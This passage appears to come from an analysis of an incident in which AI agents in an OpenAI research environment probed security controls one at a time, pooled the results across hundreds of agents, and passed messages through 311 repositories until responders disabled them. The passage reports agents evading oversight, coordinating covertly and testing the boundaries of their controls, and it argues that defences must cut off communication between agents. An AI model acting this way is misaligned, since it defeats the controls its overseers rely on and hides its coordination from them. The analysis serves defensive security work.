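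This makes the boundary between runs far more important than it looks. Once agents can pool what they find, adding defences along the path improves safety much less than the simple product implies. Even a note asking for a missing file can contribute to this, though it does no harm by itself and most security teams would worry more about the firewall. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security objective, which is sensible, but controls are less independent than they seem if an agent can test them one at a time and report the results to hundreds of others. The defence therefore also has to cut off communication between agents. On July 20, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages, and the company later removed the package service from that research environment.
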